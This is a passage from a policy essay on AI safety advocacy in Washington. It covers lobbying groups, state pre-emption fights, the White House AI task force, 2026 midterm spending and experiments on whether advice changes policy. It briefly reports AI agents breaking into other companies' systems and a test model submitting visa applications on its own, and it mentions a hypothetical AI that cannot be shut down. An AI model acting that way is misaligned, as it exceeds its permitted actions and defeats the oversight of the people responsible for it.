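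Members of the public may still respond better to other dangers. A commenter on Segerie's essay, who works on public opinion about AI, described a randomised trial by Social Change Lab with about 3,500 participants. It compared 11 possible harms from AI and found that extinction resonated least. Reading about AI in warfare even made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. Safety campaigners have worried that if they talk about everyday harms, legislators will leave out extinction altogether, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The trial suggests that, at least among the public, talking about a more familiar danger can raise concern about extinction.

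Quiet access also has political drawbacks. One reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued in the comments that experts had worked so closely with the Biden administration that Republicans turned against AI safety. Green-Lowe thought this opposition was weaker and less permanent than the reader did, but agreed that experts had been careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported.

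### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

By May 2025 CAIP, with an average staff of about six, had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. That is enough to meet roughly 50 offices once a quarter, in a Congress of 535 members. Segerie argues that one conversation changes very little and that advocates must repeat themselves, so even CAIP was too small for the method he recommends.

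CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough for about a month. In 2024 several donors each gave more than $100,000 after a half-hour call, so Green-Lowe hired more people. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Eight donors and funds turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and MIRI. Some told him that politics no longer looked like an effective way to make AI safer, and others said they had better uses for the money. Green-Lowe later commented that donors eventually called other groups more cost-effective but couldn't or wouldn't explain how they had measured this.

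He took the refusals as a sign that donors undervalue advocacy. American tax law also leads many foundations to avoid 501(c)(4) groups such as CAIP. But CAIP had weaknesses too. It hired quickly, gave some people jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members early. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies Congress. CAIP's closure is therefore better evidence that small lobbying groups can be fragile than that donors generally refuse to pay for lobbying.

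### Do radical demands help moderates?

Some campaigners hope that calls for a ban will make milder rules look reasonable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. In the 1980s Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations had raised more money as other groups became more militant. But many other things changed over the same period, so the historical record alone could not show that militancy caused the increase.

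Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each, participants read about the same moderate group and another group in its movement, and the researchers varied how radical the other group was. When the other group used methods such as violence or destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more.

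This result came from radical methods, not radical aims, so it is hard to apply to a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI has a radical aim but very conventional methods; García Martínez, for example, advises campaigners to wear a suit. The experiments would better fit Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, but they would predict more support for moderate groups, not for Stop AI. In 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them.

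A real protest had a similar effect on support for moderates. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 British people before and after activists from Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by less than three percentage points. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protest, so other events that week may have contributed.

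All these studies measured public opinion of a group, and none measured whether legislators became more willing to pass a moderate bill. The effect also depends on people seeing the groups as different. Politicians who want to discredit AI safety can obscure that difference by treating a think tank and a protest group as one movement with the same donors. Social Change Lab's trial on AI doesn't settle the question either, because it compared messages about different harms, not moderate and radical groups.

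Sanders's proposal for a ban let Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI present himself as a moderate. Researchers could test directly whether a proposed ban makes milder measures more acceptable by showing some congressional staff a bill for compulsory audits on its own, showing others the same bill alongside a ban, and comparing how many in each group would recommend the audit bill to the member they work for.

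## What can outside advisers do when the president opposes regulation?

Experts who write papers and campaigners who lobby both need officials who will listen to them. Most of the officials who had listened to RAND and GovAI left government in January 2025, when a president took office who believes that regulation would help China win the AI race. People who shared his view got access to officials instead. Those who worried about losing control of AI could still work with Congress and the states. In 2026 several alarming incidents made the White House more willing to discuss the danger, but not to make binding rules.

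### Who advised Trump

Trump first put two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of AI policy. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that their expertise was in technology investment, not in testing models.

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in an AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the work with Sacks and Marco Rubio, and Dean Ball drafted much of the plan. Ball came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, and had argued against California's SB 1047. Soon after the plan was published in July, he left for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank.

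Most of the plan was about building data centres faster, exporting American AI and removing rules. But it also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, fund research on controlling them, and make scientists with federal grants buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan doesn't credit anyone for particular ideas, so its drafters could have taken the screening rule from Jeff Alstott's 2023 proposals, from Biden's order or from any of the comments. Other experts could only assess the plan once it was public, as Brandt, Duffy, Doshi and four others did at CFR.

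### The fight over state laws

Trump's allies also wanted pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a version in the Senate, where a budget bill needs only a simple majority but must be limited to spending and revenue. Under his version, therefore, states that regulated AI companies heavily would have lost access to $500 million for AI development. Democrats argued that the wording also threatened the $42.45 billion that Congress had already set aside for broadband, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

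An unusually broad coalition opposed the ban. It included AI safety groups such as Encode, child safety campaigners, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Conservative groups, including the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project, argued that the ban would shield technology companies from laws meant to protect children. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned it within about a day.

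On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Few of the conservatives who opposed the ban said much about superintelligence. People who feared it got the result they wanted because others disliked the ban for different reasons.

The White House and its allies have kept trying since:

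- **December 2025:** Trump wanted the ban in the annual defence bill. Republican leaders gave up after Democrats and several Republican governors and legislators objected. He then signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- **March 2026:** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republican leaders hoped to attach it to popular bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.
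- **July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has answered each federal move against state AI laws with the same argument, that only Congress can override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists his replies. He is right that an executive order doesn't cancel a state law, but a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before a judge rules. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The suits may not have been decisive, since the governor had wanted changes to the act from the day he signed it.

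Congress's main attempt at a compromise is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. That draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. The narrower bill they introduced in July would bar new state duties on developers only in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. After the November elections, Trahan proposed changing the bill so that a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. For example, if the federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, a state's 24-hour deadline would survive but a 15-day one would not.

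Other comparisons would be harder. If a state required one thorough audit a year and the federal law required two superficial ones, someone would have to decide which was more protective. A floor would also leave companies with several sets of rules, which is what they wanted to avoid. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that a single national standard would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

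Some Republicans still oppose pre-emption. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to bring back a state bill that would make companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. Advisers without access to the White House can help legislators like him, as long as Congress doesn't override their work.

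### Three openings at the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. By early May officials were considering a rule that would have required government clearance before a company released such a model. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared the rule to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June Trump signed an order that made the reviews voluntary.

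The Commerce Department runs these reviews and has used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, were wary of anything that might slow development. Outsiders who want stricter reviews therefore have officials to approach, but no public procedure for doing so.

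The accord of 29 September came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. Leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI promised Trump that they would monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams for this, hire outside auditors, and create an independent committee to supervise the teams. They also promised to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. iDNES.cz (2026) reported that they have since agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027.

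These promises are not binding. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead Trump's AI task force, believes that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, because a company that misleads its investors can face legal action. The risk of legal action gives directors a reason to read an audit carefully, but it doesn't require them to act on it, and it protects investors more than the public.

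Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are Kupor, Michael and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair. Their charter, adopted on 15 October, gave them 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biological threats and "model control and accountability". Sacks will lead that study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The administration is therefore studying loss of control, but Sacks is sceptical of slowing AI down.

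Under its charter, the White House AI task force is to prepare for threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture" (capture means policy that serves an industry at the public's expense). The charter also calls for improvements under the government's existing powers, according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. Clayton has said he will consider what Congress could do, but the task force didn't discuss new laws at its first meeting.

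The task force has been firmer about incidents. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Michael is designing a system for companies to report hacks and other failures. Kupor told CNBC that the government would not just wait for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

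| Opening | Who takes part | How an outside expert could have a say |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reviews | Developers and government testers | By working for either, or persuading an official privately |
| The accord | Six companies, their auditors and an independent committee | As an auditor or a committee member |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials, with a report from the president's science advisers | In consultations, or through the science advisers |

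The task force says it will consult AI companies, other businesses, law enforcement agencies, consumer groups and civil liberties advocates, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Trump's announcement added religious organisations. Neither list names think tanks or AI researchers, so a privacy group such as EPIC has a clearer invitation than GovAI, though the task force could still hear from both.

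### What experts proposed to the force

CFR's Vinh Nguyen published his priorities for the White House AI task force within days of the announcement. They included self-regulation, the security of models that anyone can download, and talks with China (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards.

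Finance already has such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Clayton knows it well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it. He has also cited finance as a field where regulators and companies jointly developed ways to measure risk. A proposal for a similar AI body would suit both his experience and the president's dislike of regulation, so the force could adopt it without changing its views. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join the finance body, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. An AI version without these two requirements would only be another voluntary agreement.

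The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours faster technological progress, had taken a more cautious approach that August. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues chose measures that would be worth taking even if AI never automated its own development. They wanted the government to have more information and in-house expertise, and better technology for checking whether countries keep an agreement. They were not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but if it became necessary, they proposed first specifying when automated research becomes too dangerous, then giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety. An administration that opposes regulation could still usefully adopt measures like these, but they would not stop a company from building a dangerous system.

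### The government's own experts

Any of these plans would need government staff who can judge AI systems. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year. GovAI spent more than that in 2025. For a single inquiry, OpenAI gave METR computing credits worth 4 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget.

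CAISSI has no permanent director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now does both jobs. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety tests, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those tests, legislators and think tanks have to rely more on what companies publish about their own models. Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is no standard way to test an AI agent even on a task like booking a flight, because the agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still book the correct ticket.

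In October the White House planned to have three of CAISSI's senior officials report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry, which would be hard to check while the findings stay secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, also worries that treating AI as a matter of national security will increase secrecy and push aside consumer protection and civil rights.

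Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have established the centre by law and given it $300 million over three years, ten times its current budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre. A larger budget would pay for testers, but they would still need officials' permission to publish.

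### Election money

If a government won't listen, its opponents can try to elect a different one. Charities can't do this, so GovAI and most think tanks have to stay out of elections. Political committees known as super PACs can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and two networks of them fought over AI in the 2026 midterms.

Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wants stricter regulation. It says it spent more than $63 million. Of the 17 congressional candidates it backed, 10 won, or 59 per cent. Leading the Future, which opposes stricter regulation, spent at least $54 million. At least 41 of its 48 candidates won, or 85 per cent, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. The Republican it backed for a Senate seat in Mississippi later lost one of those races to a Democrat, so its final total is 41 or 42.

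Leading the Future looks much more successful on these figures. But it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a committee supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance:

(40 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.5) = 42 expected wins

The committee would expect this result even if its money had no effect. These odds are invented, but campaign records suggest that safe seats also explain much of the real figure. Just before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories.

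Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener to the House, but it can't easily take credit for his support for AI regulation, because he had written California's SB 1047 and SB 53 long before it backed him.

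The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the main author of New York's frontier AI law, who ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future about $8 million against him, and he lost. His defeat may have frightened other legislators, an effect that win rates don't measure. The race also brought safety advocates into the campaign. After OpenAI employees protested over the race, the company's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

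To measure the money's influence, researchers would need to know how the races would have gone without it and whether it changed how the winners voted. Public opinion probably mattered more in 2026. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

### The votes in the new Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses, and by 1 December had 56 seats in the Senate to the Republicans' 44 and at least 259 in the House to 173. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority delays a vote indefinitely, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if they all voted together. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and they are short of that in both.

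| Step | Votes needed if all members vote | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

These figures assume that every Democrat votes for the bill, which is optimistic for any strict rule on AI. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy are among the Republican senators who want action, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that treats AI as a leading global danger. With those two, supporters would still need two more Republicans to end a filibuster and nine more to override a veto. Opponents have an easier task, since 41 senators can block a bill and 34 can uphold Trump's veto. A donor who wants no law can therefore concentrate on a few senators.

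### Ways around a veto

Wiblin proposes that Congress begin with narrow measures that both parties like. He expects strong support for forcing companies to protect their models from Chinese spies and for stricter controls on chip exports. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches. House leaders of both parties already supported adding chip controls to the defence bill in November, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's head and a suspected Chinese agent. The controls could slow China's AI companies and strengthen America's position in any negotiation, but they wouldn't restrain American developers. Incident reports would do more to address the risk of losing control of AI, though Wiblin offers little evidence that two-thirds of Congress would vote for them.

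Advocates can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress must pass, such as the defence bill or the annual budget. Wiblin suggests using one to increase CAISI's funding. This is probably the best use of the method, because a funding increase fits a spending bill and even OpenAI supports it. However, advocates of pre-emption have tried the same method twice, so it helps whichever side has the votes. The president can also still veto such a bill, as Trump did with the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him.

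The Senate's power over appointments is less useful. Democrats can reject a nominee on their own, but Clayton and the other leaders of the force already have their posts, and an adviser such as Sacks doesn't need Senate approval. Wiblin considers using this power the least important of his proposals.

Hearings are more promising because the president can't veto them. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and call company heads to testify under oath, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested they will issue many subpoenas. Wiblin wants Congress to ask companies how much computing power they are using for their current models, and whether they have kept embarrassing safety tests secret. Senators have only a few minutes for questions, so an expert who knows which test to ask about can be very useful to them. But a committee can't order a company to change a model, and if a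 witness refuses to answer, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

Several organisations are already asking for specific policies. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for example, wants compulsory incident reports, legal liability for AI companies, and a government power to block the release of catastrophically risky models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system fails, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus's staff may be the best people for a think tank to approach if it has no allies in the White House.

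### Writing the law before the next incident

Wiblin doesn't think any of this would be enough. He wants the government to slow AI development at about the human level, so that companies have time to check their models, and he doubts that Congress would override a veto to do it. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon over the dangers of AI have done more than anything else to build support for action. He expects that only something at least as shocking, such as an AI system that nobody can fully shut down or an attack that disables essential services, would change Trump's mind or produce a two-thirds majority. He therefore wants some experts to draft careful laws now and be ready to work 100-hour weeks when such an event happens.

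This plan applies John Kingdon's idea of a policy window. Wiblin also thinks the politics would be different. Legislators who know little about AI would join the debate, and they might see disruption to AI companies as an advantage. They would need a message the public could understand, which he expects to be "ban superintelligence". Advisers who prefer a narrower measure would then have to compete with Sanders and Casar's bill.

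There is a good case against making law in these conditions. Fist and colleagues fear that public anger would lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, that would do little about the most dangerous research. Kupor opposes fixed rules even in calm times because they may be out of date almost immediately. Emergency laws also tend to last. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and some surveillance powers it meant to be temporary lasted until 2020.

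Drafting a bill before a crisis removes some of the haste, but lawmakers may then pass it even if it would not solve the problem. The legal scholar Roberta Romano made a similar criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. She argued that its rules on company boards and auditors were old proposals that their supporters had been waiting to use, and that existing research gave little reason to expect them to work. A group with a finished AI bill could likewise promote it after an accident that the bill would not have prevented. For instance, a law on securing model weights would do little to prevent a disaster caused by a company's own AI agents.

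John Coffee, another legal scholar, replied to critics like Romano that waiting for calm usually means no reform. In ordinary times industry lobbies hard and the public pays little attention, so a crisis may be the only chance to pass a strict rule. His argument fits AI policy in Washington fairly well. Trump did nothing to restrain the companies before the incidents of 2026, and even after them he accepted only voluntary promises.

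Romano proposed making emergency laws expire unless Congress renews them. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft did this with its audit rules, which would have expired after three years. Advisers could add an expiry date to any bill they prepare now, and write separate bills for a cyberattack, an engineered disease and a system that escapes control, so that legislators don't have to use one written for a different emergency. The drawback of an expiry date is that the public may have forgotten the accident by the time the law comes up for renewal, when the companies' lobbyists will still be paying attention.

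## Does outside advice change what governments do?

A think tank that drafts a bill for the next emergency hopes lawmakers will pass something they would not otherwise pass. Researchers use the term "counterfactual influence" for the difference between what a government did and what it would have done without an organisation. Nobody can observe this difference, because it depends on events that never happened.

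Several groups usually claim credit for the same success. A broad coalition opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted to drop in July 2025. If ten of the coalition's members list the vote among their achievements, a donor who reads all ten reports will see one success counted ten times. All ten may have helped, but the Senate might have voted the same way if any one of them had not taken part.

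Officials also tend to pick advisers who already agree with them. Dean Ball had argued against California's SB 1047 before he drafted much of the White House's AI Action Plan, so the plan's light approach to regulation doesn't show that he changed officials' minds.

Organisations rarely publicise their failures to influence governments, though GovAI complained openly when a British review ignored its evidence. Suppose a group sends officials 20 proposals in a year, and the officials adopt two that they had planned anyway. The group's annual report will describe those two, and it will look just like the report of a group that changed officials' minds twice.

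### Experiments with real officials

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly choosing which officials receive advice. The officials who get it and those who don't will then be alike on average, so a large difference in what they do afterwards probably comes from the advice. Researchers can't do this with a single executive order, but they have done it with ordinary bills and policies.

For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked with a staff member of the Veterans Caucus in an American state legislature. For each of 76 members of the lower house, he randomly picked four of 16 bills on veterans. The staff member met each legislator alone, handed over a page of research on each of the four bills, and explained what the bill would cost and how it would change the law. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 per cent of the others.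 Party and ideology can't explain the gap, because each legislator was briefed on some bills and not on others.

The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. They seem to have helped legislators act on an existing inclination, with little sign that they converted opponents. One bill had a serious drafting error, and legislators who had heard about the error were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the sponsor had corrected it by then. This is only one bill, and Zelizer picked it out after the event, but it suggests that legislators took in what they heard.

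The conditions were unusually favourable. Helping veterans is popular, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups. The legislators worked part-time and had few staff, so a page of research was more useful to them than it would be to a US senator. Co-sponsoring a bill also commits a legislator to little, and ten of the 16 bills never reached the floor.

A briefing that persuades one legislator can also sway colleagues. Most of these legislators shared a suite of offices with one or two colleagues they had chosen. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) estimated that for every ten legislators persuaded by a briefing, eight of their officemates were also persuaded, usually some weeks later. The exact ratio is uncertain. In the second of Zelizer's two experiments, the estimated effect of a staff briefing fell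 from 16.7 points to 4.4 once he allowed for differences between bills and legislators, according to the supplementary materials for *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2018).

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Information from a lobbyist did not make legislators more supportive in any of them.

The first took place in the legislature where Zelizer had run his briefings. This time a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some of the 81 legislators in person, and a member of the legislature's staff gave others the same information. Legislators co-sponsored 16.3 per cent of bills when they had no briefing, 13.5 per cent after meeting the campaigner and 26.7 per cent after meeting the staff member.

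In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed research to about 200 legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support for education programmes. In the first year, legislators tweeted 1.4 per cent of the time when they had received the research and 2.9 per cent when they had received only the request. In a repeat the following year, the rates were 2.4 and 3.4 per cent. In the last experiment, nobody tweeted, whether or not they had received the email.

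Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust neutral staff and are wary of lobbyists. The evidence about staff is weaker than the raw figures suggest, because the staff member had by chance been given two bills that were popular anyway. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the gain fell from about ten points to 4.0, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3.1, so the staff member may have had no effect. The result for the campaigner is firmer, because the margin of error rules out a gain as large as the five points Zelizer found earlier.

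All four experiments tested whether a lobbyist could win over rank-and-file legislators once a bill was nearly final. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may matter more when someone is drafting a bill, amending it in committee or deciding whether it gets a hearing. They also cite an experiment by Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in which lobbying a legislator's staff was effective over dinner but not in the capitol building.

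The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, which presented several trials showing that such letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town sent these letters. About 32 per cent of towns in the comparison group did, and attending the talk raised the likelihood by ten percentage points.

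Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors came, so the average effect of an invitation was smaller:

0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 percentage points

Reminder letters are also about as easy a policy as a mayor can adopt, because they are cheap, bring in money, and a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without a long fight. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the talk may have worked simply by reminding mayors that the letters existed, and that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well.

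In a separate experiment, the researchers offered 764 Brazilian officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 to see the results, and they changed their beliefs more when a study had a large sample. About a quarter did not change their beliefs.

Good evidence is often not enough to make governments act, even when it comes from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 67 departments in 30 American cities had run with a specialist research team. Most of the trials tested small changes to letters or emails, such as plainer wording. The cities had adopted only 27 per cent of the changes they tested. They had adopted 30 per cent (10 of 33) of those that clearly improved results and 25 per cent (4 of 16) of those that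 did nothing or made matters worse. Experts asked to guess these last two figures had expected 47 and 11 per cent.

Adoption depended on whether the city already sent the letter. Cities adopted 67 per cent of changes to existing messages and 12 per cent of new messages. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia, since a reworded letter goes out with the next mailing, while somebody has to keep sending a new one.

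### Which research Congress cites

These experiments cover small decisions. For national policy, researchers have mostly had only citation counts, which show what officials read or wanted to appear to have read.

Left and right cite research at very different rates. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) matched policy documents to the scientific papers they cite. KRCU (2025), an American public radio station, reported that the study found Democratic committees drew on science at almost double the Republican rate, and that the gap among think tanks was fivefold. In their January 2024 draft, Furnas and colleagues report that when a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it made on average 188 more scientific citations in the following two-year Congress.

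The two sides also rely on different papers. Of nearly 200,000 papers cited, only 6.7 per cent were cited by both, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science*.

In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) looked at which reports American government bodies cite. The cited reports that drew on scientific research came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies or international organisations. But committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did. One would expect this pattern if politicians often choose a position first and look for support afterwards.

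Kim and colleagues' data end in 2021, before think tanks published most of their work on frontier AI. If congressional committees still cite different think tanks when party control changes, their citations will shift when Democrats take control in January 2027, even without new research. The number of citations GovAI or RAND receives would then partly reflect the election result.

### What carries over to AI

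The lesson from the cities about inertia fits the AI cases well. European campaigners got binding duties by widening a law that the EU was already writing. British campaigners needed a new law and still don't have one. ControlAI's shutdown clause failed, but there was at least a government bill to attach it to. Illinois adapted California's SB 53 within a year. A think tank probably has a much better chance if it can turn its idea into an amendment to something officials already have than if it asks for a new agency.

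The officemates in Zelizer's study also resemble the parliamentarians who introduced colleagues to ControlAI in London. Around two-fifths of ControlAI's signatures did not come directly from a briefing, so counting only those that did would understate its work.

Other results are harder to apply to AI policy. None of the experiments dealt with a proposal that rich companies were fighting. The Brazilian mayors could also look at trials of tax letters elsewhere, but no government has banned superintelligence and measured the result, so advisers on AI have to argue from model tests, accidents and analogies. Someone who discounts that kind of evidence has less reason to change their mind than the mayors had.

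The lobbyists' failure is a bigger concern for ControlAI than for RAND. Much like the lobbyists, ControlAI asks rank-and-file members to take a public position, although it often reaches them before any bill exists. Jeff Alstott and his colleagues at RAND wrote text for officials who had asked for it, and no experiment has tested the effect of doing that. Drafters also don't need to be persuasive on average. RAND's work would have been worthwhile if it changed just one clause of one important order.

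ControlAI could test its own method quite cheaply. It could randomly choose half of the parliamentarians it has never contacted, write to them first, and compare the two halves after six months. It would have to count everyone it wrote to, including those who refused a meeting. Its published conversion rate leaves them out. Parliamentarians in different halves would talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller, but ControlAI could limit this by assigning close allies to the same half.

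### Testing a single case

Most influence on AI policy concerns a single law or order, and the people who advised on it weren't chosen at random. Political scientists study such cases through process tracing. They list the competing explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it.

If a think tank caused a clause in a law, its proposal must have reached the drafters before they wrote the clause. Researchers call this a hoop test. The think tank's claim of influence fails if the proposal arrived later, but an earlier arrival proves very little. An email in which a drafter pastes in the think tank's paragraph would be a "smoking gun", because it is very hard to explain any other way. The absence of such an email proves little, since most of them stay private.

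Much evidence falls between these two. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability, shows how much such evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. For example, a researcher might start with a prior of 0.3, meaning a 0.3 probability that the claim is true before looking at the new evidence. The researcher then finds the same unusual phrase in the think tank's report and the clause, and judges that such a match is four times as likely if the report caused the clause as if it didn't.

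odds before = 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43

odds after = 0.43 × 4 ≈ 1.71

probability after = 1.71 ÷ (1 + 1.71) ≈ 0.63

The same calculation can be done with 100 imaginary clauses. The think tank caused 30 of them and had no part in the other 70. The phrase appears in 80 per cent of the 30 and 20 per cent of the 70, which keeps the ratio at four to one. That gives 24 matching clauses that the think tank caused and 14 that it didn't, so the probability that it caused a matching clause is 24 out of 38, or about 0.63.

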